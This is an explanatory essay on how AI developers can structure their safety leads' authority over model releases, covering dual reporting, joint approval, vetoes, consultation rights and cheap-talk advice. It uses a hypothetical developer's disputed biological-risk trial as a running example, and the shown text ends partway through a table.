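# Dual-reporting structures for safety roles inside AI developers

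## Reporting lines and the release decision

In most companies, each employee reports to one manager, who sets their work and has the main say over their pay, promotion and dismissal. In a dual-reporting structure, an employee reports to two. Companies tend to use this structure for people whose job includes finding fault with the company, such as risk officers in banks, because someone who depends entirely on one executive may hesitate to bring that executive bad news. Developers of large AI models have a similar problem, because they make money by releasing models but also employ people to judge whether a new model is too dangerous to release. When safety and revenue conflict, the outcome depends partly on whom those people report to and what they have the power to stop.

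### Who decides on a release

The safety lead is the executive or officer responsible for judging and limiting the risks of a developer's models, whatever their title. The safety lead's staff test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They also design safeguards against misuse and estimate the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with those safeguards in place. The commercial head is responsible for products, revenue or release dates, and has to explain launch delays to customers and investors. The commercial head also wants to avoid a disaster, and the safety lead knows that the business funds the safety staff, but they disagree about how long a given doubt about safety should delay a release.

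Releasing a model involves deciding whether the company's own staff may use it, which customers get it first and with what safeguards, and whether the company keeps it on its own computers or publishes it for anyone to copy. The last choice matters a great deal because a developer that keeps control of a model can restrict it later. Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, points out that nobody can take back a model once its developer has open-sourced it. Schuett also notes that developers cannot test for every relevant ability and that they discover some long after deployment. Whoever decides therefore has incomplete evidence, and waiting would nearly always provide a little more.

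Many developers have published a frontier safety framework, a policy for testing their most capable models and deciding whether to build or release them. In the frameworks that Schuett examined in 2024, developers committed to pausing if their safeguards were inadequate for a model's abilities. But someone has to judge what counts as adequate. Schuett argues that because a pause would be extremely costly, the people involved have strong incentives to conclude that the safeguards are adequate.

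The chief executive normally appoints both the safety lead and the commercial head, sets their budgets and settles their disputes. The chief executive is therefore their common superior, the lowest person with authority over both. The board of directors is above the chief executive. It sets strategic priorities, oversees risk and can replace senior executives. Boards do not usually handle individual launches and are badly placed to do so. Schuett explains that directors from outside the company work part-time and rely for information on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. The board's strongest power, dismissing the chief executive, is a blunt one. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and some of them then had to resign after protests inside and outside the company.

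### An invented case

Larkfield, a hypothetical developer, is two weeks from launching a new model. Under its framework, the model needs stronger safeguards before release if it raises an untrained person's score on a test of biological-weapons planning by 10 points or more over what that person could score using a search engine. Thirty volunteers took the test, half with the model's help, and those with the model scored 8 points higher on average. With so few volunteers, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, so the true effect could be zero or nearly twice the 10-point threshold.

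The safety lead and the commercial head both report to the chief executive. The safety lead wants six more weeks to repeat the trial with four times as many people while strengthening the safeguards. The commercial head wants to keep the release date because customers have planned around it, a competitor is about to release something similar, and the measured result is under the limit.

Each of them has a reasonable position, and the extra six weeks might not settle the matter. A second trial with four times as many volunteers would halve the margin of error, to about five and a half points. If it also came out at 8, the limit of 10 would still lie inside the margin. With evidence this thin, Larkfield's decision could easily depend on who has the burden of proof. If the launch goes ahead unless the chief executive stops it, the safety lead has to show that the model is dangerous, but if it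 needs the safety lead's signature, the commercial head has to show that the model is safe enough.

### Two arrangements under one name

Properly used, "dual reporting" means that one person has two superiors, as when Larkfield's safety lead answers to both the chief executive and a board committee. People also use the term loosely when two people each hold some power over the same decision, which is better called "overlapping authority". An example is a joint-approval rule, under which no model launches until both the safety lead and the commercial head have signed.

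A company can have dual reporting without shared control over releases, or shared control without dual reporting. Suppose that Larkfield's safety lead reports to the chief executive and a board committee, but the chief executive alone decides on launches. The safety lead then has two superiors but no power over the release. The safety lead can still raise concerns with the committee and, if it must consent to a dismissal, has some protection for doing so. Now suppose that both executives report only to the chief executive, but every launch needs both their signatures. Nobody at Larkfield has two superiors, but the safety lead can hold up a launch. The weakness of this arrangement is that the chief executive can replace a safety lead who refuses to sign with one who will.

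Companies that give one person two superiors often divide the supervision between them. The functional superior sets the person's mandate and judges the work, and the administrative superior handles pay and daily management. Internal auditors commonly report functionally to the board and administratively to the chief executive. At Larkfield, a board committee might approve the safety lead's testing plan and assess the results each year, while the chief executive set the salary and ran the weekly meetings.

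The division may not hold up in practice. A superior who controls someone's bonus can penalise disagreement without changing the mandate. Stuckenbruck (1979), in *The Matrix Organization*, found that engineers who worked for both a department head and a project manager usually saw the department head as the real boss. The department head had more influence over their appraisals and promotions, and they would return to that department when the project ended. He also distrusted descriptions in which a person answers to one manager for technical direction only, or to another for budget and schedule only. In reality, he wrote, such people simply have two bosses. His engineers ranked well below a safety lead, but the lesson probably applies to safety leads too. An outsider learns less from the labels on the two lines than from a list of who can appoint, assess, pay and dismiss the person.

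The three lines model, published by the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, applies a similar division to whole departments. As Schuett describes it, the first line provides products and services and is ultimately responsible for managing the risks that come with them. The second line supplies expertise, and monitors and challenges the first. Internal auditors form the third line. They stay out of daily operations and tell the board how far it can trust what the other two lines report. Most listed companies use the model, and it is especially popular in finance, though it has critics. Schuett saw no sign in public information in 2024 that frontier AI developers had adopted it.

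Larkfield's commercial head belongs in the first line. The safety lead may belong only partly in the second, because staff who build a model's safeguards are doing first-line work, and if they also grade those safeguards, they are checking their own work. The three lines model also doesn't settle the dispute over the launch date, because the second line's task is to challenge, and a commercial head can listen to a challenge and proceed anyway.

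### The case for one superior

An old and respectable objection to dual reporting is that nobody should have two bosses. Henri Fayol, a French mining engineer and one of the founders of management theory, called this principle unity of command. Voxted (2017), in *100 years of Henri Fayol*, regards it as the central principle of Fayol's theory and quotes the standard English version: "For any action whatsoever, an employee should receive orders from one superior only."

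Fayol had given his reasons for opposing dual command in a 1908 speech, which Wren, Bedeian and Breeze published in translation in *The foundations of Henri Fayol's administrative theory*. He argued that two people almost never see a matter in exactly the same way. He also argued that justice requires each person to bear responsibility for their own actions and no one else's, which is hard to arrange when two people share command. Under dual command, he said, staff become confused and despondent, and the superiors quarrel. If this continues, one superior has to leave and single command returns, with the business weakened.

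Fayol treated overlapping authority as the same fault as giving an employee two bosses. He described two partners, often relatives, who own a business and never divide authority between them because they trust that goodwill will be enough. Eventually one pushes the other out, and he observed that it is not certain the better one stays. An AI developer runs the same risk if a safety lead and a commercial head share power over launches. If one of them has to leave, the company may not keep the one who was right.

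Fayol, who had marriage in mind, advised people who couldn't avoid dual command to divide their duties so carefully that they hardly overlapped, though he doubted that this would end all conflict. Larkfield can give testing to one executive and sales to the other, but it can't divide the decision on whether to launch the model in two weeks.

It seems fairer to treat Fayol's rule as an experienced manager's prediction than as a finding, because his evidence was mainly his own career. His company recovered after 1888 with the same mines, factories and employees, and he concluded that better administration was the only cause. This is a single case, reported by the manager who led the recovery, with no similar firm for comparison. He also credited planning and discipline, so the recovery is weak evidence for unity of command in particular.

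Fayol was also less rigid than his rule suggests. A question that has to go up one department's hierarchy and down another's moves slowly, and he admitted in 1908 that managers constantly have to trade respect for the chain of command against the need for a timely response. His solution was the "gang plank", which HRM Guide's *Classical organization theory modified* describes as letting people in different departments deal directly with each other, cutting out the hierarchy. In his best-known work, published in a journal in 1916 and as a book in 1917, Fayol required the superiors on both sides to permit the contact and allowed it only while the two people agreed. Once they disagreed, the matter went back up the chain. He even thought people could bypass the chain in an emergency. Reshef, in *General and Industrial Management*, a set of notes on the book, reports his view that departing from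 the chain needlessly is an error, but that keeping to it when the business suffers is a greater one.

Fayol recommended that department heads meet regularly under a higher authority, and thought an hour a week could prevent many misunderstandings. He saw some use in opposition at these meetings, as long as discussion stopped after the decision.

Under strict unity of command, Larkfield's safety lead and commercial head would try to agree on a release date. If they failed, they would take the question to the chief executive and both follow the answer. This procedure is simple, and everyone would know who decided. But it is only as good as the chief executive's judgement, because the safety lead would have nobody else to ask, and a chief executive who has promised investors a launch is not neutral about delaying it.

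### The case for two

The American aerospace industry deliberately broke Fayol's rule. In the 1950s and 1960s, according to Stuckenbruck, its companies had many projects that were too complex for any one department but too small to justify a separate organisation with its own staff. Under an arrangement called matrix organisation, they lent specialists from permanent departments to temporary projects, and each specialist answered to both a department head and a project manager.

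Defenders of the matrix structure argue that departments see problems too narrowly. Stuckenbruck quotes an industry saying that "an engineer attacks every problem as if it had an engineering solution." A project manager looks at the whole problem but may care too much about time and cost, while a department head may pursue technical excellence and let the schedule slip. In a matrix, the two have to negotiate. Stuckenbruck described this as deliberately using conflict to get a better job done, which is the part of the argument most relevant to safety roles. A matrix also lets projects share scarce experts, who keep their ties to colleagues in their own field.

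There is little evidence that a matrix structure works. Stuckenbruck wrote that nothing indicated that multiple authority leads to ineffectiveness, which does not show that it helps. He also held that a matrix will succeed if everyone involved believes in it, but this is hard to test because a defender can blame any failure on a lack of belief. Management researchers who began a study in 1977 and interviewed academics at 20 leading business schools were more critical. They wrote in McKinsey Quarterly that the matrix "often bogs down hopelessly in practice". *Shifting gears to matrix* records another complaint, that without unity of command it becomes very difficult to establish who is accountable. This difficulty would be a serious defect if Larkfield's model did help someone to build a weapon.

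Stanley Davis and Paul Lawrence published the best-known list of problems with matrix organizations in their 1977 book *Matrix* and again in *Harvard Business Review* in 1978. According to Stuckenbruck, they named nine problems and thought that conventional companies have many of them too, though to a somewhat lesser degree.

Davis and Lawrence considered power struggles inevitable in a matrix, because its designers deliberately divide power, and thought that companies could only keep the struggles from becoming destructive. "Decision strangulation" occurs when managers must clear every issue with every department, or keep referring disagreements up both chains of command. Larkfield could lose the argument this way two weeks before a launch, because time could run out before the disagreement was settled. "Groupitis" is the mistaken belief that a matrix requires people to make every decision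 in a meeting. Davis and Lawrence thought anarchy, in which a company breaks down under stress, was unlikely, and even less likely where the agreements about who does what are explicit.

Three of the faults matter less for a single senior post: the overhead cost of extra managers, which tends to fall with time; "layering", or matrices inside matrices; and "navel gazing", in which staff neglect the outside world because they are absorbed in internal relations. "Sinking" is more relevant because a safety lead with two superiors holds a post at the top of the company. Davis and Lawrence observed that a matrix is hard to sustain at that level and tends to slide down to lower levels, where it thrives.

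The remaining fault is collapse in an economic crunch. Companies that adopted the matrix in good years drop it in bad ones, when top management decides that the organisation needs firmer control. This may be the most damaging of the nine for a safety role, because the pressure that makes a chief executive impatient with a second line of command also makes the safety lead need one.

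## Overlapping authority, from advice to veto

A second superior may protect a safety lead's job, but the safety lead also needs some power over launches. That power can range from advance notice of a launch to a veto over it. The table below applies six levels of this power to Larkfield, where the safety lead wants six more weeks and the commercial head wants to launch in two. It assumes for now that neither appeals to the chief executive.

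| Safety lead's power | What it means at Larkfield | If the two never agree |
|---|---|---|
| To be informed | The safety lead learns the release date and the plan | Launch on the date |
| To advise | The safety lead argues for six more weeks before anyone decides | Launch on the date |
| To recommend, with a written reply required | The commercial head must explain in writing why the launch should not wait | Launch on the date, once the reply exists |
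| To delay for a fixed time | The safety lead holds the launch for, say, 30 days | Launch 30 days late |
| To approve jointly | The launch needs both signatures | No launch |
| To veto | The launch goes ahead unless the safety lead forbids it | No launch, if the safety lead acts in time |

A consultation right combines the right to be informed with the right to advise. Requiring the commercial head to reply in writing adds little formal authority, but it creates a record. If Larkfield's model later helped someone build a weapon, investigators would read the commercial head's explanation of why the trial's result was good enough. A commercial head who expects this may think harder before writing that explanation.

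A power to delay suits disagreements that more time can settle. Thirty days would give Larkfield's safety lead about four of the six weeks, perhaps enough to strengthen the safeguards but not to finish a second trial. The commercial head knows that the launch will go ahead on day 31, and so has little reason to negotiate before then.

Joint approval and a veto have the same effect when the two executives openly disagree, but they differ when the safety lead does nothing. Under joint approval, an unsigned form blocks the launch, so an illness or a vacant post can delay it, whereas under a veto the launch goes ahead even if the safety lead is ill or still reading the results. Colleagues will also notice and remember a veto, while a safety lead whose signature is required can withhold it for a week just by asking for more data.

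Joint approval can also work against safety after a release, because a deadlock that would have kept the model from customers before launch now leaves it in use. If Larkfield also needed both signatures to restrict or withdraw a model, the commercial head could block the safety lead from doing so. A developer that prioritizes caution would require both signatures to release a model but only the safety lead's to restrict it.

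The default also determines who bears the burden of proof. If the true effect of Larkfield's model is 8 points, as measured, the commercial head would need about 900 volunteers instead of 30 to show that it is below the limit of 10, and the safety lead could never show that it is above 10. So whoever bears the burden of proof loses, at least for the next few months. A commercial head who needed the signature would probably get it by offering the stronger safeguards that the framework requires above 10 points. If the safety lead could only advise, the commercial head would not need to offer them.

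### Formal and real authority

The person with the right to decide is not always the person who decides. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. They argue that real authority depends on who has the information.

In their model, a superior and a subordinate can carry out one of several projects, or none. The projects look alike until someone investigates. Each puts some effort into investigating and learns either everything about the projects or nothing. An informed superior picks their own favourite. An uninformed superior does best to accept an informed subordinate's proposal if their interests overlap enough, because a blind choice could turn out much worse. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

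The superior's expected gain is EB + (1 − E)eαB, minus the cost of investigating. E and e are the probabilities that the superior and the subordinate, respectively, are informed, B is the superior's gain from their favourite project, and α is the fraction of B the superior can expect when the subordinate chooses. Suppose Larkfield's chief executive has a 20% chance of understanding a trial well enough to judge it unaided, and the safety lead has a 90% chance. The chief executive then decides independently in 20% of cases and follows the safety lead's recommendation in another 72% (0.8 × 0.9), so a safety lead with no veto can still decide most launches. In the remaining 8%, neither of them knows enough to judge.

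This depends on α, which measures how far the chief executive can trust the safety lead's choices. In the model, the superior investigates more when α is low. A chief executive who believes the safety lead would delay anything will seek guidance elsewhere, and at Larkfield the commercial head is ready to give it. Aghion and Tirole's basic model has only one subordinate, so it probably overstates how often an adviser gets their way when the superior also has a rival adviser.

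The same reasoning shows how a safety lead can hold a veto and decide very little. Suppose the staff who run the tests work for the commercial head, and the results arrive the evening before the launch. The safety lead can refuse, but has little time to find grounds for refusing. Aghion and Tirole observe that company directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report. They also show that superiors with too many decisions to make lose control of them, and that the more urgent a decision is, the less worthwhile it is to investigate. Their example of urgency is a product that a better one will soon replace, which describes most AI models. A subordinate with a project that the superior would dislike might even propose it late to leave less time for checking, although the delay could itself arouse suspicion.

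An uninformed safety lead with a veto can withhold approval to get information, which an uninformed adviser cannot do. Aghion and Tirole note that if some projects would harm the superior, and the superior can verify the evidence, the superior can refuse every project until the subordinate rules out the harmful ones. Larkfield's safety lead could likewise refuse to sign until the test data arrive. This works only if the safety lead can recognise adequate data and is willing to miss the launch date.

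Authority also affects how hard people look for information. In the model, giving the subordinate the right to decide makes the subordinate investigate more and the superior less, because people gain less from knowing something when others can overrule them. This is an argument for a veto, since a safety lead whose findings can stop a launch has more reason to run another trial.

But a veto may also make other people less candid. Aghion and Tirole find that subordinates whose aims differ sharply from their superior's do better to withhold what they know, because a well-informed superior is more likely to overrule them. Larkfield's engineers might tell an adviser about a worrying result but hide it from someone who could cancel their launch. The model doesn't show which effect is larger. A developer that grants a veto therefore has good reason to give the safety lead direct access to test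 results, so that the veto doesn't depend on what the engineers choose to report.

### One signature or two

Two competent, honest reviewers can still make mistakes. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986) studied how an organisation's structure affects whether its members' errors become errors of the organisation. Requiring more approvals makes an organisation less likely to accept a bad project but more likely to reject a good one. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) extended their analysis to committees.

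If two reviewers each independently approve an unsafe model with probability 0.2, and both must approve, the model gets through with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If one approval is enough, the model is blocked only when both reject it, so it gets through with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36.

| Rule | Chance of releasing an unsafe model | Chance of releasing a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 0.20 | 0.90 |
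| Both must approve | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| Either can approve | 0.36 | 0.99 |

Compared with a single reviewer, joint approval stops 16 more out of every 100 unsafe models, but also 9 more out of every 100 safe ones. Whether this is a good trade depends on how common unsafe models are and how much harm they do. Sah and Stiglitz give a condition under which unanimity is the best rule. With the figures used here, it requires that, before any review, the expected loss from unsafe models be at least 0.5625 times the expected gain from safe ones. If one model in 20 is unsafe, joint approval is worth having when the loss from an unsafe release is at least 11 times the gain from a safe one. If one in 100 is unsafe, the loss has to be about 56 times the gain.

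A release that helps someone start an epidemic would easily pass that test, but one that gives customers bad restaurant advice would not. The calculation therefore supports joint approval only for some kinds of risk. It also leaves out the burden of the second review, which would make the test slightly harder to pass.

The timing of the reviews matters too. If the second reviewer looks only at models that the first has approved, the company saves some work. But Sah and Stiglitz point out that sequential review can add delay, during which competitors may reduce a project's value. With two weeks left, Larkfield would do better to have both executives review the evidence at the same time.

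### When both reviewers make the same mistake

The figure of 0.04 is correct only if the reviewers' errors are independent, meaning that an unsafe model that gets past one reviewer is no more likely than usual to get past the other. If their errors are correlated, the probability that both approve an unsafe model is p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is each reviewer's probability of approving it and ρ is the correlation between their decisions. At ρ = 0.5, an unsafe model gets through with probability 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, three times the earlier figure. At ρ = 1, the probability is 0.2, the same as with one reviewer.

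Correlation between reviewers also reduces, in the same proportion, the extra safe models that joint approval blocks. At ρ = 0.5, a safe model is approved with probability 0.855, compared with 0.81 if the reviewers are independent. Adding a second signature then has half the benefit and half the drawback, but the company still pays for the whole review.

Shared data are the most obvious cause of correlation. Larkfield's two executives are reading results from the same trial of 30 people. If the volunteers who used the model were unusually poor at biology, both executives saw results that understated the danger.

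Hospitals have the same trouble when they require two nurses to check a medicine. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and Raban (2021) observed 298 nurses giving medicines to children. Only about 1% of the required double-checks were fully independent. In nearly all the others, the second nurse already knew the first one's answer, and these checks brought no significant benefit. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* and warned that a second check that isn't independent risks merely confirming the first. Larkfield could address this by having each executive write down a judgement before seeing the other's, and by giving the safety lead some evidence that the commercial head's staff didn't produce.

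A second checker needs experience as well as independence. In a randomised simulation trial (*Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection?*, 2026), independent checks helped experienced nurses find more errors but did not help early-career nurses. The independent checks also took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

A shared superior raises ρ because pressure from above reaches both reviewers in the same cases. A chief executive who has promised investors a particular launch will press both reviewers about that launch and neither about a minor update. A difference in rank between the reviewers has a similar effect. Zhao and colleagues note that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior nurse's preparation. A safety lead two grades below the commercial head could hesitate in the same way.

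Shared pay weakens joint approval in two ways. A bonus for launching on time makes both executives more willing to approve any model, which raises p. If each passed unsafe models with probability 0.4, joint approval would release 16 of every 100 unsafe models even if their errors were independent. And if the bonus is largest for the most valuable launches, both executives are most tempted to approve the same models, which raises ρ.

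AI tools could become another common cause if both executives' staff use them to read test results. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast the answers to 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against 0.1 to 0.3 typically reported for human forecasters. This figure is not directly a value for ρ, because Spiro subtracted the outcome from each forecast, so two models that answered 50% to every question would have had perfectly correlated errors. The models were also old, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, so better models may not solve the problem. Using a different company's model for the second review therefore gives less protection than it appears to.

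Adding a reviewer can also change how everyone else behaves. The political scientist Scott Sagan gave three reasons why more guards might make a nuclear site less secure. A single cause can defeat all the guards (common-mode error), each guard can leave the work to the others (social shirking), and people who feel protected can take more risks (overcompensation). Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a security system as its operators added guards, and the results supported two of the three reasons, including common-mode error. At an AI developer, shirking would be a commercial head who stops reading safety reports because the safety lead has to sign anyway.

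### The dispute over a veto

Banking supplies some of the best evidence that a power to refuse can work. In *Playing the devil's advocate*, Berg (2014) studied about 76,000 mortgage applications at a large European bank between 2008 and 2011. The bank paid loan officers by the volume they lent and risk managers a fixed salary. Loan officers could approve safer applications alone, but the riskier 11% also needed a risk manager's approval. Berg compared similar loans on either side of the boundary between these two groups. The bank moved that boundary in May 2009, so Berg could also compare the same kinds of loan before and after the change. In both comparisons, the risk managers' involvement cut defaults by more than half.

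The effect is visible even in the raw figures. Before May 2009, a loan officer could decide alone on loans below 100% of the property's value to borrowers in the bank's third and fourth rating classes, and 5.26% of those borrowers defaulted. Above 100%, a risk manager also had to agree, and only 1.77% defaulted, although a larger loan on the same property is normally riskier.

The risk managers never spoke to borrowers and worked from the same documents as the loan officers. They differed mainly in how the bank paid and judged them. This suggests that separate pay can make a second approval valuable even when both reviewers share the same data. In a talk on the study, Berg compared the risk manager to the devil's advocate, who argues against candidates for sainthood in the Catholic Church. The devil's advocate knows no more than anyone else and rarely gets a candidate rejected, but other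 people behave better because someone will argue against the candidate. If safety leads have the same effect, counting their vetoes would understate their influence.

The comparison has limits. Lower defaults show that risk managers stopped bad loans but don't show how many good ones they refused. The bank also made thousands of loan decisions and could see within two years which loans had failed. An AI developer makes a few large release decisions a year and may never find out whether a model it held back was dangerous.

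This last difficulty underlies the objection that a veto makes a company too cautious. If a released model causes a disaster, people will blame the safety lead who approved it. If the safety lead blocks a harmless model, nobody can prove that it was harmless. Berg's bank had a similar imbalance because it blamed excessive defaults on risk management and not on the loan officers. The bank limited the resulting caution through an implicit commitment that risk managers would accept a certain share of applications, and they approved about 80%. Such a quota would be reckless for an AI developer, because its next three models might all be dangerous.

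A better answer is to limit the veto to the most serious risks, as Sah and Stiglitz's calculation would suggest. Aghion and Tirole give another reason to limit it, which is that subordinates show more initiative under a superior known for intervening only in important matters. But the company then has to define which risks qualify, and the wording can decide whether a launch goes ahead. If Larkfield's veto applied when the measured effect reached 10 points, the safety lead could not use it, because the trial measured 8. If it applied whenever the margin of error included 10, the safety lead could stop the launch. People may also try to keep their work outside the veto's scope. Berg had to check for loan officers who changed an application's details after the first entry to avoid a risk manager's review, though allowing for this did not change his main result. The equivalent at Larkfield would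 be to rerun the test with easier settings until the score came out lower.

Fayol's first objection would have been deadlock. The usual reply is to set a time limit, either on the veto or on the decision. If the veto itself lapses after 30 days, the commercial head can simply wait it out. If instead the safety lead has five working days to approve or refuse with reasons, a refusal still stands, and the launch can't stall because nobody answered. Berg's risk managers usually answered within a day or two, although a mortgage is far easier to assess than a frontier model.

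The remaining objection is that two people who share a decision can each blame the other for it. Zhao and colleagues describe this among nurses, who may pay less attention because a colleague is also checking. Sah and Stiglitz reach a related conclusion mathematically, that more important decisions need more approvals and each person's approval then matters less. Larkfield could reduce the confusion by having each person sign a different statement. The safety lead would sign an estimate of the residual risk, and the commercial head would sign a statement that the launch plan includes the safeguards the estimate depends on.

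Some companies may prefer to let the chief executive override a veto, provided that the chief executive gives written reasons. This breaks the deadlock and shows who took the risk. It also makes overruling the safety lead more burdensome, and Aghion and Tirole show that when reversing a decision is burdensome, a superior does so only if the gain outweighs the burden. A chief executive would therefore tend to leave the safety lead's minor refusals alone, but would have more reason to override a refusal that blocks a very valuable launch, because the memo takes the same effort and far more money is at stake. An override rule is likely to fail for those launches unless the written reasons go to someone who can act on them, such as a board committee, before the model is released.

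## The right to be consulted

A right to be consulted does not include the power to stop a launch, so its value depends on which decisions require consultation, how early the consultation happens, what information the adviser can see, and whether the decision-maker has to respond in writing.

### The terms of the right

A rule that the commercial head must consult the safety lead on "major releases" leaves room for argument about which releases are major, so a list works better. At Larkfield, the list might cover any new model, any removal of a safeguard, and any extension of access. The list should include access for Larkfield's own staff, who might otherwise start using a model weeks before anyone asks about its risks.

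Timing largely determines whether advice can change anything. Two weeks before the launch, a six-week delay means breaking promises to customers. If the commercial head had consulted the safety lead three months earlier, the first trial could have included 120 volunteers instead of 30, and the launch date might not have had to move. A company could go further and place safety staff in the product team from the start, though that has drawbacks.

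The safety lead also needs access to the model, the raw results and the engineers who ran the tests. A summary of Larkfield's trial, for example, might report that the average result was under the limit but leave out the margin of error.

A written reply is most useful if it arrives before the launch and addresses the actual objection. The safety lead can then see which part of the argument failed to persuade while there is still time to find better evidence.

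### Consultation in both directions

The safety lead's decisions also burden other people. A fair rule would therefore require the commercial head to consult the safety lead before setting a launch date, and the safety lead to consult the commercial head before imposing a test or restriction that delays a launch.

The commercial head would learn how long the tests take and which results would require stronger safeguards, and could then give customers a provisional date. The safety lead would learn what a delay costs and what customers want the model for. If most of Larkfield's early customers want it for writing software, the safety lead might accept a launch on the original date with biology questions blocked while the second trial runs. Neither executive is likely to think of this alone, because the safety lead doesn't know what the customers need and the commercial head doesn't know which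 abilities cause the concern.

The safety lead's duty to consult the commercial head needs a short time limit, perhaps two working days, or the commercial head could delay a test by being slow to discuss it. The duty also needs an exception for emergencies. A safety lead who finds that customers are using a released model to plan an attack should restrict the model first and consult afterwards.

### The data protection officer

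The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, contains a detailed version of this right. Public bodies must appoint a data protection officer, and so must companies whose core business involves monitoring people, or handling sensitive data about them, on a large scale. Article 39 requires the officer to advise the organisation on its legal duties and monitor whether it meets them. Article 38 sets out the officer's position in the organisation.

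The organisation must involve the officer "properly and in a timely manner" in all issues relating to personal data, and provide the necessary resources and access to the data and the operations that use them. In guidelines adopted in 2017, the Article 29 Working Party, a group of EU data protection regulators, interpreted "timely" as the earliest stage possible and recommended inviting the officer to management meetings. It also recommended, as good practice, recording the reasons for rejecting the officer's advice. Article 38 does not require a written reply.

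Nobody may instruct the officer on how to do the job. The Working Party explains that this rules out telling the officer what result to reach, how to investigate a complaint or whether to consult the regulator. But the rule gives the officer no power over the organisation's decisions. If Larkfield adopted the same rule, the chief executive could launch the model against the safety lead's advice, but could not tell the safety lead to report that the residual risk was acceptable.

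The organisation may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing the job. The Working Party interprets penalties to include delayed promotion, the refusal of benefits that other employees receive, and the threat of either. The officer also reports directly to the highest level of management, and the Working Party wants officers to be able to explain their dissent to those managers.

The officer may have other duties as long as they create no conflict of interest. In a 2023 case about an officer dismissed by the company X-FAB Dresden, the EU's highest court, the CJEU, held that a conflict may exist if the officer's other role involves deciding why and how the organisation uses personal data. By the same logic, Larkfield's safety lead should not also be responsible for meeting launch dates.

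National laws can strengthen an officer's protection from dismissal, but, as the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner explains, they cannot force a company to keep an officer who has lost the necessary professional qualities or has a conflict of interest. The rule is stricter for the EU's own institutions, which need the consent of an outside regulator, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), to dismiss an officer before the end of a term. The EDPS (2026) adopted a binding procedure for such requests in January 2026. An AI developer could copy this rule by requiring the consent of a board committee, although a committee is less independent than a regulator.

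### How well the law works in practice

In 2023, 25 data protection authorities jointly examined whether organisations were following these rules. Of the 61,962 organisations and officers they contacted, 17,490 replied (15,108 organisations and 2,382 officers). The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the regulators' joint body, published the results in *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024), which mostly gives the median of the national results.

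Only 23% of respondents said that the organisation consulted its officer every time it handled a data protection issue. Another 28% said that it did so 75% to 99% of the time. About 42% said that the officer always had enough information. While 35% said that the organisation always recorded its reasons for rejecting the officer's advice, 21% did not know or would not answer. About 14% said that the officer received instructions on how to do the job, which the law forbids.

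Officers gave less favourable answers than organisations did, as these averages of the national results show.

| Answer | Organisations | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| The officer is consulted every time | 28% | 21% |
| The officer always has enough information | 55% | 40% |
| The organisation follows the officer's opinions "very well" | 61% | 47% |

The EDPB warns that organisations may have presented themselves favourably. The gap may also partly reflect differences between countries, because most authorities questioned either organisations or officers, not both.

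Between 0% and 4.35% of respondents in each country reported that an organisation had dismissed or penalised its officer for doing the job. More respondents, 17% on average, said that the organisation did not expect its officer to report to top management at all. The most common reporting frequency was once or twice a year, which would be too rare for a safety lead to brief the board before most launches.

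The EDPB called the findings encouraging when it announced them, since most respondents said that organisations usually consulted their officers and followed their advice fairly well. The findings are less encouraging about what an AI developer's internal policy could achieve. Many organisations still consult their officers only some of the time, even though regulators can fine a company up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules on data protection officers. The survey did not measure whether consultation led to better protection of personal data.

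### Why sincere advice can fail

A chief executive who always consults the safety lead may still learn little, because the chief executive knows that the safety lead wants a particular outcome. Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled this problem in *Strategic Information Transmission*, in which an adviser sends a decider a message about something only the adviser knows. Economists call such a message "cheap talk" because the adviser can send any message without penalty and the decider cannot check it.

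Wolitzky's MIT lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2024) work through a simple version. The adviser knows a number θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The decider chooses a number a and loses (θ − a)², so the decider's ideal choice is θ. The adviser loses (θ + b − a)², so the adviser always wants the choice to be higher by b. Both know b.

Suppose Larkfield's chief executive is considering a delay of up to 10 weeks. Let θ be the fraction of those 10 weeks that the chief executive would choose after seeing everything the safety lead has seen. The safety lead is more cautious and would always add one week, so the gap between their preferred delays, as a fraction of the 10 weeks, is b = 0.1.

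The safety lead cannot credibly give an exact figure for how long a delay should be. If the chief executive took the figure at face value, a safety lead whose evidence justified three weeks by the chief executive's standard would ask for four. The chief executive would learn to subtract a week, which would give the safety lead a reason to add two. This can happen even if the safety lead sincerely believes the company needs the longer delay. Refusing to exaggerate may not help, because a chief executive who expects exaggeration will discount an honest figure too.

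A vaguer message can be credible. Suppose the safety lead says only "short" or "long", and the chief executive takes "short" to mean less than three weeks and "long" to mean more. The chief executive then chooses the middle of the range, either 1.5 weeks or 6.5. A safety lead whose evidence points to two weeks would like three, and 1.5 is closer to three than 6.5 is, so the safety lead does better by truthfully saying "short". If the evidence points to exactly three weeks, the safety lead would like four, which is 2.5 weeks from either choice. The boundary therefore has to be at three weeks.

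More generally, each range must be 4b wider than the one below it. If the lowest range has width w, then N ranges have a total width of Nw + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since w must be positive, N different messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b < 1.

The table shows how this applies to three safety leads. Each error is the root-mean-square difference from the delay the chief executive would choose with full information.

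| Safety lead's extra caution | Most messages possible | What the chief executive can learn | Error after hearing advice | Error if the safety lead decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a week (b = 0.05) | 3 | Under 1.3 weeks, 1.3 to 4.7, or over 4.7 | 1.3 weeks | 0.5 weeks |
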